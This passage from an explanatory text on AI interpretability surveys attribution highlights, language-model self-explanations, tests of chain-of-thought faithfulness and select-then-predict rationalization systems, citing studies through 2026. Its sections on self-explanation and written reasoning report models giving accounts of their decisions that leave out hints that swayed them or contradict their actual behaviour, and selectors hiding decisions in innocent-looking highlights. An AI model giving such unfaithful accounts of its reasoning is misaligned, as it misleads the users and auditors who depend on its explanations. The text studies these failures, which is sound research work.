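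A lender that judges highlights by customer satisfaction could easily draw the wrong conclusion. If complaints fall after it starts sending highlights, they may have cleared up misunderstandings, or they may have persuaded women with valid complaints not to make them. To find out which, the lender would have to review a random sample of refusals and check whether the people who stopped complaining had no grounds to complain.

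### Why a clean highlight doesn't prove fairness

Several studies reviewed by Deck and colleagues show that people can make a biased model produce explanations that look innocent. So a highlight that contains no sensitive feature doesn't prove the model is fair, even setting aside proxies and honest errors. This matters most when the company under suspicion also supplies the explanation. Deck and colleagues cite research showing that companies have an incentive to choose the explanation least likely to reveal unfair treatment.

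Deck and colleagues cite a formal proof that someone who sees only a single explanation, without access to the model, can't tell whether it is untruthful.

A highlight on "sex" is more useful to an auditor than highlights that leave it out, since a company has little reason to invent evidence against itself. The highlight can still be wrong, so the auditor should change the recorded sex on many applications and rerun the model. If "sex" isn't highlighted, the auditor should run the same test anyway, and also compare approval rates for men and women, both overall and, where possible, among people who would have repaid.

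## Asking a language model which words it used

If the moderation site replaces its classifier with a chatbot, it can get highlights without an attribution method by asking the chatbot which words made a comment toxic. The reply is a self-explanation, a language model's account of its own answer. Getting one takes a single request, whereas LIME needs many runs of the model, and it works even if the company behind the chatbot keeps the weights secret.

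A chatbot's list of words is also a different kind of evidence from an attribution score. The score comes from a calculation on the model, such as removing a word and recording the change in the output. The chatbot produces its list like any other text, one token at a time, and nothing guarantees that the list matches the computation behind the verdict. Suppose the chatbot, like the toy classifier, rejects every comment about the mayor. If the site asks why it rejected "The mayor is an idiot", the chatbot will probably list "idiot", because people usually explain such a rejection that way.

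*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes two ways in which the list could still be right. The same weights produce the verdict and the list, so the model might be able to draw on its own workings when it produces the list. Or the model might imitate people so well in both tasks that its verdicts depend on the words people would name. The second way fails when the model relies on a shortcut, which is when the site most needs a faithful explanation.

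Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three language models to decide whether two database records described the same thing, such as a camera, and to score how much each field or word contributed to the decision. The prompts defined the scores but didn't say how to calculate them. When asked how they had calculated them, the models gave answers that were largely inconsistent with one another. Across ten datasets, the self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Methods that repeatedly altered the records and reran the model did much better but were prohibitively expensive.

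As a compromise, Teofili and colleagues collect the top-scoring features from three styles of prompt and focus on these when searching for changes that flip the decision. This produced explanations about as good as the computationally intensive ones with as little as a tenth of the computation. The self-explanations only guide the search, and the evidence comes from rerunning the model on the changed inputs.

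### Removing the words and asking again

In an earlier experiment, which Madsen and colleagues describe, researchers asked ChatGPT to rate its own confidence and the importance of each word. The ratings were poorly calibrated, and ChatGPT resisted classifying texts with missing information. Madsen and colleagues made use of this reluctance in their self-consistency test. For a film review, it works like this:

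1. Ask the model whether the review is positive, negative, neutral or unknown, and mention that some words may be blacked out.
2. Ask it to list the most important words, without which nobody could determine the sentiment.
3. Replace the listed words in the review with the word "REDACTED".
4. Open a new session and ask the first question again about the altered review. In the old session, the earlier requests could influence the answer.
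5. If the model can no longer classify the review, the list passes. If it still gives the original verdict, the list fails, because the model didn't need those words.

They tested two other types of explanation in a similar way. In a redaction, the model blacks out the important words itself. In a counterfactual, the model edits the text so that it would give the opposite answer. In one example, a Llama 2 model advised against hiring an applicant with a biology degree for a software job. When the researchers asked for a small edit that would make it recommend hiring the applicant, the model changed the degree to computer science. In a new session, it recommended hiring the applicant with the edited résumé, so the counterfactual passed the test.

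The study covered five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which were current in 2023. On film reviews, the most faithful type of explanation was counterfactuals for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral and redactions for the larger Falcon model. Faithfulness also depended on the task. The largest Llama 2 model gave faithful counterfactuals only for film reviews, while its word lists were faithful only for a simple set of reading questions and for judging whether one text follows from another. Rewording the prompts made little difference for that model. So even if a chatbot explains its verdicts on film reviews faithfully, a moderation site can't assume it will do the same for comments.

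The test is strict about missing words. In the comment with two insults, a list containing only "idiot" fails because "moron" is enough for the same verdict. The test is lenient about extra words, so a very long list passes easily because the model has little left to classify. Madsen and colleagues didn't see models black out whole texts, but their test doesn't compare the listed words with the same number of random words.

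They also discarded every text the model had classified wrongly. Otherwise, a model that classified a positive review as negative could pass the counterfactual test without changing anything, because the review would already be classified as negative. But discarding these texts leaves out the model's mistakes, which are often the decisions people most want explained.

An unfaithful explanation doesn't prove that a model can't explain itself, because another prompt might have worked. Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary users may accept an explanation uncritically, so even one naturally worded prompt that produces unfaithful explanations is a serious problem.

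### Larger and newer models

*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) later used the same approach as its main measure when training models to explain themselves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) applied the counterfactual version to ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Larger models were much better at changing their own answers. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

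A large model could pass this test by writing convincing negative reviews, without any insight into its own decisions. If it changes "excellent" to "terrible" in a film review, almost any competent classifier will change its verdict. To test whether larger models know more about themselves, researchers could check whether a model's edits flip its own answers more often than they flip other models' answers.

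In one version of the experiment, Kalyvas and colleagues first asked the model for the main reasons behind its answer, then told it to edit those parts. The edits became smaller, and the explanations became more plausible because they overlapped more with the words people had marked. But the explanations also became less faithful, because the edits changed the model's answer less often.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, by checking whether their written explanations help others predict them. A model might first decide whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predict its answer for a second patient who differs in one or two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

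gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 percent, the gain is 0.04/0.20, or 20 percent. On 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a successful edit, which doesn't compare the model's explanations with those of other models.

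But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose to go straight, and explained this by the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would go straight again.

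Model size mattered less here. Gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones. In a task of predicting people's income, explanations were more often misleading when the second person differed from the first in education, but not when they differed in sex or race. This is some evidence against the suspicion that models specifically hide their use of sex and race, though it comes from only one task.

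### Comparison with human and computed highlights

Brandl and Eberle, in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, asked four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to classify texts and list the words that supported the answer. They compared these lists with words that people had marked. The agreement scores are on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

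| Texts | Task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from English film reviews | Positive or negative? | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News articles | Signs of excessive overtime? | 0.21–0.48 |
| News articles | Signs of abuse of vulnerable workers? | 0.12–0.17 |
| Wikipedia passages | Do they support a claim about climate change? | 0.12–0.24 |

All these figures measure plausibility. Agreement was highest where a few obvious words settle the question, such as "hours" for overtime. The figures for the climate claims are low partly because the task is hard, since the human annotators' agreement with one another averaged only 0.36.

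To measure faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked words and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They tested the film reviews and the articles on forced labor, but not the climate claims. Masking the first 5 to 10 percent of words from the self-explanations usually had at least as much effect as masking the words people marked. It also had more effect than masking the words chosen by two computed methods, gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation.

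However, the comparison gives the self-explanations an advantage. A list doesn't rank its words, so the researchers searched for the masking order that reduced the model's preference fastest. They did the same for the human marks, but for the computed methods they used each method's own ranking. Masking the self-explanation words in random order had a smaller effect. The experiment shows that the lists contained words that mattered to the model, but not that the model could identify which mattered most.

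The computed methods often gave their highest scores to formatting tokens, such as the token that marks the start of the text. These scores may be faithful, since the model needs such tokens to work properly, but they don't help a reader who wants to know which part of an article indicates forced labor.

Teofili and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Brandl and Eberle about computed explanations, probably in part because the two studies used different methods. Teofili and colleagues' methods altered the input and reran the model, which resembles the test of faithfulness, while Brandl and Eberle's used gradients or related calculations inside the network.

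Gradients aren't available for a chatbot whose weights are secret. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) argue against asking the model to explain itself instead, because its explanation relies on the process it is supposed to check. They propose a method that needs only prompts and responses, and highlights whole sentences because single words are ambiguous out of context.

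The method first trains a surrogate model on many of the chatbot's responses. The surrogate gives each pair of prompt and response a number called its energy, which is low if they fit together. It learns this by comparing real pairs with mismatched ones. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences behind a particular part of the response, by making this quantity as small as possible:

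energy(selected sentences, response part) − energy(remaining sentences, response part) + λ × amount selected

Suppose a selected sentence has an energy of 1 with the response part, and the remaining sentences have an energy of 4, so the difference is −3. Reversing the selection would make the difference +3, so training favors the first selection. The last term penalizes selecting the whole prompt.

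Once trained, the surrogate network produces highlights without querying the chatbot again. Rezaee and colleagues report that the quality of these highlights is competitive with other methods. But the surrogate learns which sentences tend to go together, and a prompt sentence can fit the response without having influenced it. The researchers choose mismatched pairs to try to prevent simple matching by topic, and they describe their results as observations rather than proof of cause. If a highlight matters, the user can check it by deleting the sentence and running the chatbot again.

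### Reasons that the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often read this chain of thought as an explanation. To test whether it is faithful, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023 and found reasoning that left out the influence of the hints. Chen and colleagues applied it in 2025 to models trained to reason at length. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints in 39 percent of cases.

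Other hints are less obvious. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports a test in which a black square marked the correct answers to some example questions and one option in the final question. When the square changed a model's answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned it 3 percent of the time, and three models trained to reason at length mentioned it 17 to 35 percent of the time.

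A model may mention a hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93 percent of its reasoning texts but in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 95.5 and 72.5 percent. Users who see only the final answer could therefore miss a reason that the model had written down.

DeepSeek-R1's 95.5 percent is far above the earlier 39 percent, but the studies used different questions, hints, and methods of deciding what counts as a mention. The method of deciding can matter a lot. In *Lie to Me*, the overall rate was 69.7 percent when a Claude Sonnet model judged the texts, and 82.6 percent with a combination of pattern matching and other models.

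Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than false. Any short account of a large computation has to leave something out. They repeated the test on three small models and found that the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80 percent of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then sampled the reasoning many times and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention it:

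1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples in which the model gave the hinted answer, and c is the number of those that mention the hint. If 2 of 10 samples mention it, the chance that at least one of three samples drawn from the 10 does so is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent. For one model and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90 percent with 16 samples. For hints hidden in metadata or marked by black squares, the chance hardly rose as the number of samples drawn increased.

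Zaman and Srivastava take the different curves as evidence that the model was leaving out the professor for lack of space. But the chance of at least one mention rises with k whenever a sample has any chance of mentioning the hint. If each sample independently had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 samples would be 89 percent. With a 0.5 percent chance per sample, it would be only 8 percent. Different rates of mentioning the hints could therefore produce both curves. In any case, a user normally sees only one sample.

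A second experiment supports them better. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing the hint, but that never mentioned the hint, and attached it to the question with the hint removed. This generally made the hinted answer more likely, so the reasoning wasn't just a justification added after the decision. But when metadata revealed the answer directly, most of the hint's effect usually bypassed the reasoning.

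Whether an omission matters depends on who reads the explanation. Suppose a bank's chatbot refuses a loan after a clerk notes "I would refuse", and its explanation mentions only the applicant's debts. The debts may have contributed to the refusal, so the explanation may be incomplete rather than false. But the applicant also needs to know about the note to contest the decision.

### Faithfulness or consistency

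*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* objects that all tests comparing a model's answers before and after a change measure only consistency. Parcalabescu and Frank reason that different parts of a network could produce the answer and the explanation, and the two could still agree. Consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness but doesn't prove it.

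The objection is weaker against a list of necessary words than against a model's statement that it followed a principle, because researchers can test the list directly by removing the words.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure, CC-SHAP, that requires no changes to the text. It uses Shapley values to calculate how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of numbers. The score is 1 if the proportions are identical and can fall to −1. Suppose "mayor" has a share of 0.9 in the answer and "idiot" 0.1, but the shares are reversed for the explanation. The score is then (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9)/(0.9² + 0.1²), or about 0.22, which is low because the shares differ. Parcalabescu and Frank think the measure gets a step closer to the model's workings, but they still call it a measure of consistency.

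They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 models. For one Llama 2 model judging pairs of sentences, 1 to 65 percent of explanations passed, depending on the test. GPT-2 got 100 percent on the hint test and 0 percent on a test that replaced its reasoning with dots. Its answers were insensitive to both changes, and an unchanged answer passes the hint test but fails the other.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, examined what happens when developers train a model to do well on one of these tests. For each question, they sampled several pieces of reasoning, scored them with one test and trained the model toward the best-scoring one. They used three models and two sets of questions. Four of the tests changed the reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with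 dots or paraphrasing it.

Training for one of these four tests improved the score on another in 96 of 144 cases, or two-thirds. But training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. To do well on both tests, a model should change its answer when its reasoning contains a mistake but keep it when only the wording changes. A model that learns to react to mistakes may also react to paraphrasing.

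A fifth test makes the model unlearn the knowledge used in a step of its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. Training for this test carried over better to the other tests, improving scores in 47 of 55 cases. But the gains were generally small, and Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of the tests validly measures faithfulness. If a developer advertises more faithful explanations after training on one test, users should ask for the results on the others.

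## Using a model that must decide from its highlights

Attribution scores and self-explanations leave the black box in place and try to describe it. Another response to unfaithful explanations is to stop using black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for this wherever a decision can seriously affect someone's life:

1. An explanation that matched the black box completely would be a model in its own right, so people could use it and throw the black box away.
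2. An explanation that doesn't match completely is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which one.
3. A readable model is its own explanation, so the two can't disagree.
4. On tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or missed payments, readable models are often as accurate as black boxes.
5. So people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions.

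This argument is most convincing against surrogates that imitate a whole model. A counterfactual explanation of a single loan decision, by contrast, can be much shorter than the model and still be completely true. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse the decision differs from person to person, and that the lender's data may leave out important circumstances.

A surrogate can also reproduce every decision and still be unfaithful. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. A surrogate might imitate it with a rule about race, even though the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a secret scoring system that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

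COMPAS is also Rudin's main example of needless complexity. It uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, three rules had similar error rates. They predict an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses
- anyone with more than three earlier offenses

Anyone can see without an attribution method that these rules treat an 18-year-old man differently from an 18-year-old woman. The rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes than a 130-entry form does. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, 73 percent of such forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

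However, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if the company published it. The comparison shows that a model with 130 factors may predict no better than one with three, but it doesn't show how a neural network would have done. In the pneumonia project, the neural network ranked patients clearly better than logistic regression did.

Rudin replies that good readable models take more work, but that the work is worthwhile because these models help people find errors in the data. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, different methods performed within 1 percent of one another on a fixed dataset, while correcting the data improved the results significantly. Rudin suggests banning black boxes where an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least making companies report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Under the milder rule, people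 would test the accuracy of readable models for each use instead of arguing about it in general.

### Text, pictures and human readers

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tabular data. For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains, but thinks researchers can make these networks interpretable in some ways without losing accuracy.

Simple models have more trouble with text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, predicted beer ratings from reviews with a neural network and with a simpler model based on single words and two-word phrases. With 260,000 reviews, the average squared error was 0.0087 for the network and 0.0154 for the simpler model. With 1.58 million reviews, the simpler model still had an error of 0.0100, and its 7.3 million features were too many for anyone to read in full, though a reader could look up the weight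 of any phrase.

Even a short model doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues and by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed that people who see an accurate account can still decide less fairly or miss more mistakes. These results weaken the assumption that a faithful account is enough to protect people, though they don't make readable models unfaithful.

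### Selecting words before deciding

Lei and colleagues proposed a compromise for text. Their system has two neural networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks some words, and a predictor receives only those words and makes the decision. The predictor can be as complicated as its designers like, because it has no access to the rest of the text.

Nobody marks the right words for training. The two networks learn together by minimizing a cost, where zₜ is 1 if the selector picks word t and 0 if it doesn't:

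cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ × Σ zₜ + λ₂ × Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The λ₁ term penalizes long highlights, and the λ₂ term penalizes scattered ones. Suppose λ₁ is 0.0003, one of the values Lei and colleagues used, and λ₂ is twice that. Three neighboring words in the middle of a review get a penalty of 3 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0021, because the selection switches on once and off once. Three separate words get a penalty of 0.0045, because there are six switches. The scattered words are therefore the better choice only if they reduce the squared error by over 0.0024 more than the neighboring words do.

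For ratings of a beer's appearance, the selector picked 14 percent of the words, and 96 percent of these were in sentences about appearance. The figure was 81 percent for highlights of about the same length chosen by attention weights. These two percentages measure plausibility. The system's error was close to that of a network that read the full text.

Training the two networks together is unstable, so Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, separated the steps in a method they call FRESH:

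1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts.
2. Score the words with any attribution method and keep the highest-scoring ones.
3. Train a new classifier that only ever sees the words that remain.

The attribution scores don't have to be faithful to the original classifier, because the new one makes the decisions. The table gives the best result for each system as an F1 score, where 1 is perfect:

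| Task | Words kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading questions | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

A fall from 0.90 to 0.81 nearly doubles the distance from a perfect score. How much the score falls also depends on how the words are chosen. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) tested FRESH with several attribution methods. On Yelp reviews, words picked by DeepLIFT gave a score of 97.1, slightly above the 96.9 for full texts.

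The small loss on long film reviews is less impressive because the highlights are long. These reviews average 728 words, so a 30 percent highlight is about 218 words. Jain and colleagues found that people judged a review correctly 84 percent of the time from a random unbroken stretch of that length, compared with 92 percent from a stretch that FRESH had chosen.

### A perfect highlight that explains nothing

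*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes the main attraction of these systems as a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. That guarantee covers only the predictor, because the selector still reads every word and can make the decision itself.

Suppose the selector has learned to recognize positive reviews. It picks "the" whenever a review is positive and "a" whenever it is negative:

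- **The** plot is a delight.
- The plot is **a** mess.

The predictor learns to answer "positive" when the highlight is "the" and "negative" when it is "a". If the selector always classifies the reviews correctly, the predictor is always right too. The highlight is faithful to the predictor, which used only that word, and it has a perfect sufficiency of 0. But it doesn't show the reader that the system classified the first review as positive because of "delight", a word the predictor never received. Replacing "delight" with "bore" would reverse the decision, although the highlight implies that the word had no effect.

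The training objective can even favor this code. In the first review, "The" and "delight" are each a single word at one end of the text, so their penalties are equal. But some negative reviews also contain "delight", so a predictor given only that word should output a score slightly below 1. If the score is 0.9, the squared error is 0.01, while the error for "The" is 0. Better training data wouldn't solve the problem, because the selector creates the connection between "The" and praise.

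*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this failure degeneration. In one of its examples, a reviewer wrote that a beer looked "pretty gross" and resembled swamp water. Lei and colleagues' method selected words including "yellow" and two instances of "no", but not "gross".

The paper's remedy is a third network that tries to predict the label from the words left over. The selector pays a penalty if this network does too well:

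penalty = max(0, predictor's loss − leftover network's loss + h)

Here h is the advantage the highlight should have over the leftovers. Suppose h is 0.5 and the predictor's loss is 0.1. If the selector leaves out "delight", the third network can also reach a loss of 0.1, so the penalty is 0.5. If the leftovers are useless, the third network can only guess, so its loss is about 0.69 and the penalty is 0. The paper proves that ideal highlights minimize the full training cost, but training may not find them. The penalty also favors longer highlights when a text contains many clues.

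*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) instead makes selectors compete. One picks words that support the correct label, and a rival picks words that support a wrong one. Commas and periods are then a poor way to signal the label, because the rival can find them in almost any text. *FR* (2022) makes the selector and the predictor share the network that reads the text. According to *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, FR worked best among the remedies that give the predictor some access to information from the full text.

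### Hidden decisions and what readers assume

A selector can also mislead people by highlighting a sensible-looking word. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed by its length. The selector decides that the review is negative because it mentions Iran, then passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. If the film were about Hawaii, the system would classify the review as positive. This could happen if developers train the selector to imitate human highlights, since people would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. An auditor could expose this by replacing "Iran" and rerunning both networks.

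Jacovi and Goldberg looked for hidden codes in real systems by training a separate classifier to guess a system's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. For the method of Lei and colleagues, the classifier was right 41 percent of the time on news topics, where chance is 25 percent, and 69 percent on long film reviews, where chance is 50 percent. For FRESH, the figures were 35 and 54 percent. Chance is a weak comparison, because always guessing the system's most common answer could beat it. The results show that the positions contained information about the decisions. This is enough to undermine a guarantee that the predictors didn't use that information, but Jacovi and Goldberg concede that it doesn't prove they did.

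Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that readers usually understand a highlight in one of two ways. A reader may take it as a summary, meaning that the system picked out the important parts of the text before it had an answer, then decided from those parts. Or the reader may take it as evidence the system collected to support a decision it had already made. A select-then-predict system guarantees neither, because its selector may decide on an answer before choosing the highlight. The highlight then isn't necessarily a neutral summary, and it may leave out the evidence behind the selector's decision.

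Suppose a system reads a long, mixed review of a book holder and highlights only "nice", and someone disputes its decision because they suspect it ignored the product's sturdiness. They can't check this from the highlight, since the selector may have considered sturdiness before choosing "nice". Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explain why it selects a particular passage or how the classifier uses that passage.

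Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative reverses the order, so the predictor first decides from the full text. A selector then picks words, and the system checks that the predictor gives the same answer when it is given only those words. The selector can't influence the decision, and accuracy doesn't fall. With the toy classifier, the highlight "mayor" in "The mayor is an idiot" passes the check, but "idiot" fails because the classifier would accept that word on its own.

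The check shows only that the words are enough for the decision, not that the decision depended on them. It also requires a predictor that can handle incomplete texts, so Jacovi and Goldberg include randomly highlighted texts in its training.

### Language models with explanations built in

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs applied the idea of building in explanations to a complete language model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls its two conditions for faithful attribution scores validity and agreement. Validity means that training has prepared the model for changes such as masking a word. Agreement means that the scores correctly predict the effect of such a change:

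|actual change in output − predicted change| ≤ tolerance

If the scores predict that masking "idiot" will lower the output by 1.2 and the output falls by 1.5, the prediction and the result agree at a tolerance of 0.5 but not at 0.1.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, so it learns by restoring masked tokens throughout its training. Text with masked words is therefore a valid input for it. Madsen and colleagues did something similar in the last stage of RoBERTa's training, but Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B this way from the start.

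To get agreement, Guide Labs inserted a concept module just before the model's output. It divides the logit of each possible token into three parts:

logit = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The team used other models to label the training text with more than 33,000 named concepts for topics and writing styles. Steerling-8B learns to recognize these concepts and finds the unnamed ones on its own. Because the last step is a plain sum, anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept added to a logit. Other penalties during training discourage the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones and push the remainder toward zero.

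The guarantee is weaker for highlighted input words. The paper scores them with integrated gradients, using the placeholder for hidden tokens as the baseline. The model is trained on inputs containing the placeholder, but this doesn't make a word's score match the effect of masking it, as the score of 0 for "good" in "not good" illustrates. The calculation also uses blends of the placeholder and the word, while in training each position held one or the other. The paper's four measures of interpretability all concern concepts, so they don't show how well the word scores predict the effect of masking.

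The named concepts can also hide information, much as "the" and "a" did. In the paper's example, a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender, so its contribution to the output would be correct but its name would mislead people. Eight people rated how well the names of 34 concepts fitted lists of each concept's typical words. The names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This is encouraging, but 34 is a tiny sample of the 33,000 concepts.

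Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the module reduced performance by a small amount that didn't grow with scale. All four interpretability measures improved as the models grew. The smallest models don't reliably show how the module affects performance in large ones, because it made up about 89 percent of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 percent of the 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B.

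After the second stage of training, concepts accounted for 88 percent of the total size of the contributions to Steerling-8B's logits. This figure includes unnamed concepts, so it overstates how much of an answer a person could understand from the named ones.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, about 11 percent below the average of six open models of similar size, which scored between 48.2 and 67.3 percent. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 percent on six benchmarks, about 26 percent below the average of five comparable models, which scored between 27.9 and 55.4 percent. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so these gaps don't reflect the effect of interpretability alone.

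Some of the design choices did noticeably lower performance. During the first stage of training, the team gradually raised the typical share of hidden tokens to 80 percent, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. A second stage with more varied masking and different data raised the score from 29.8 to 46.4 percent. The team also tried removing the remainder in a smaller model, so that every prediction had to pass through the concepts, but performance fell so much that they kept the remainder.
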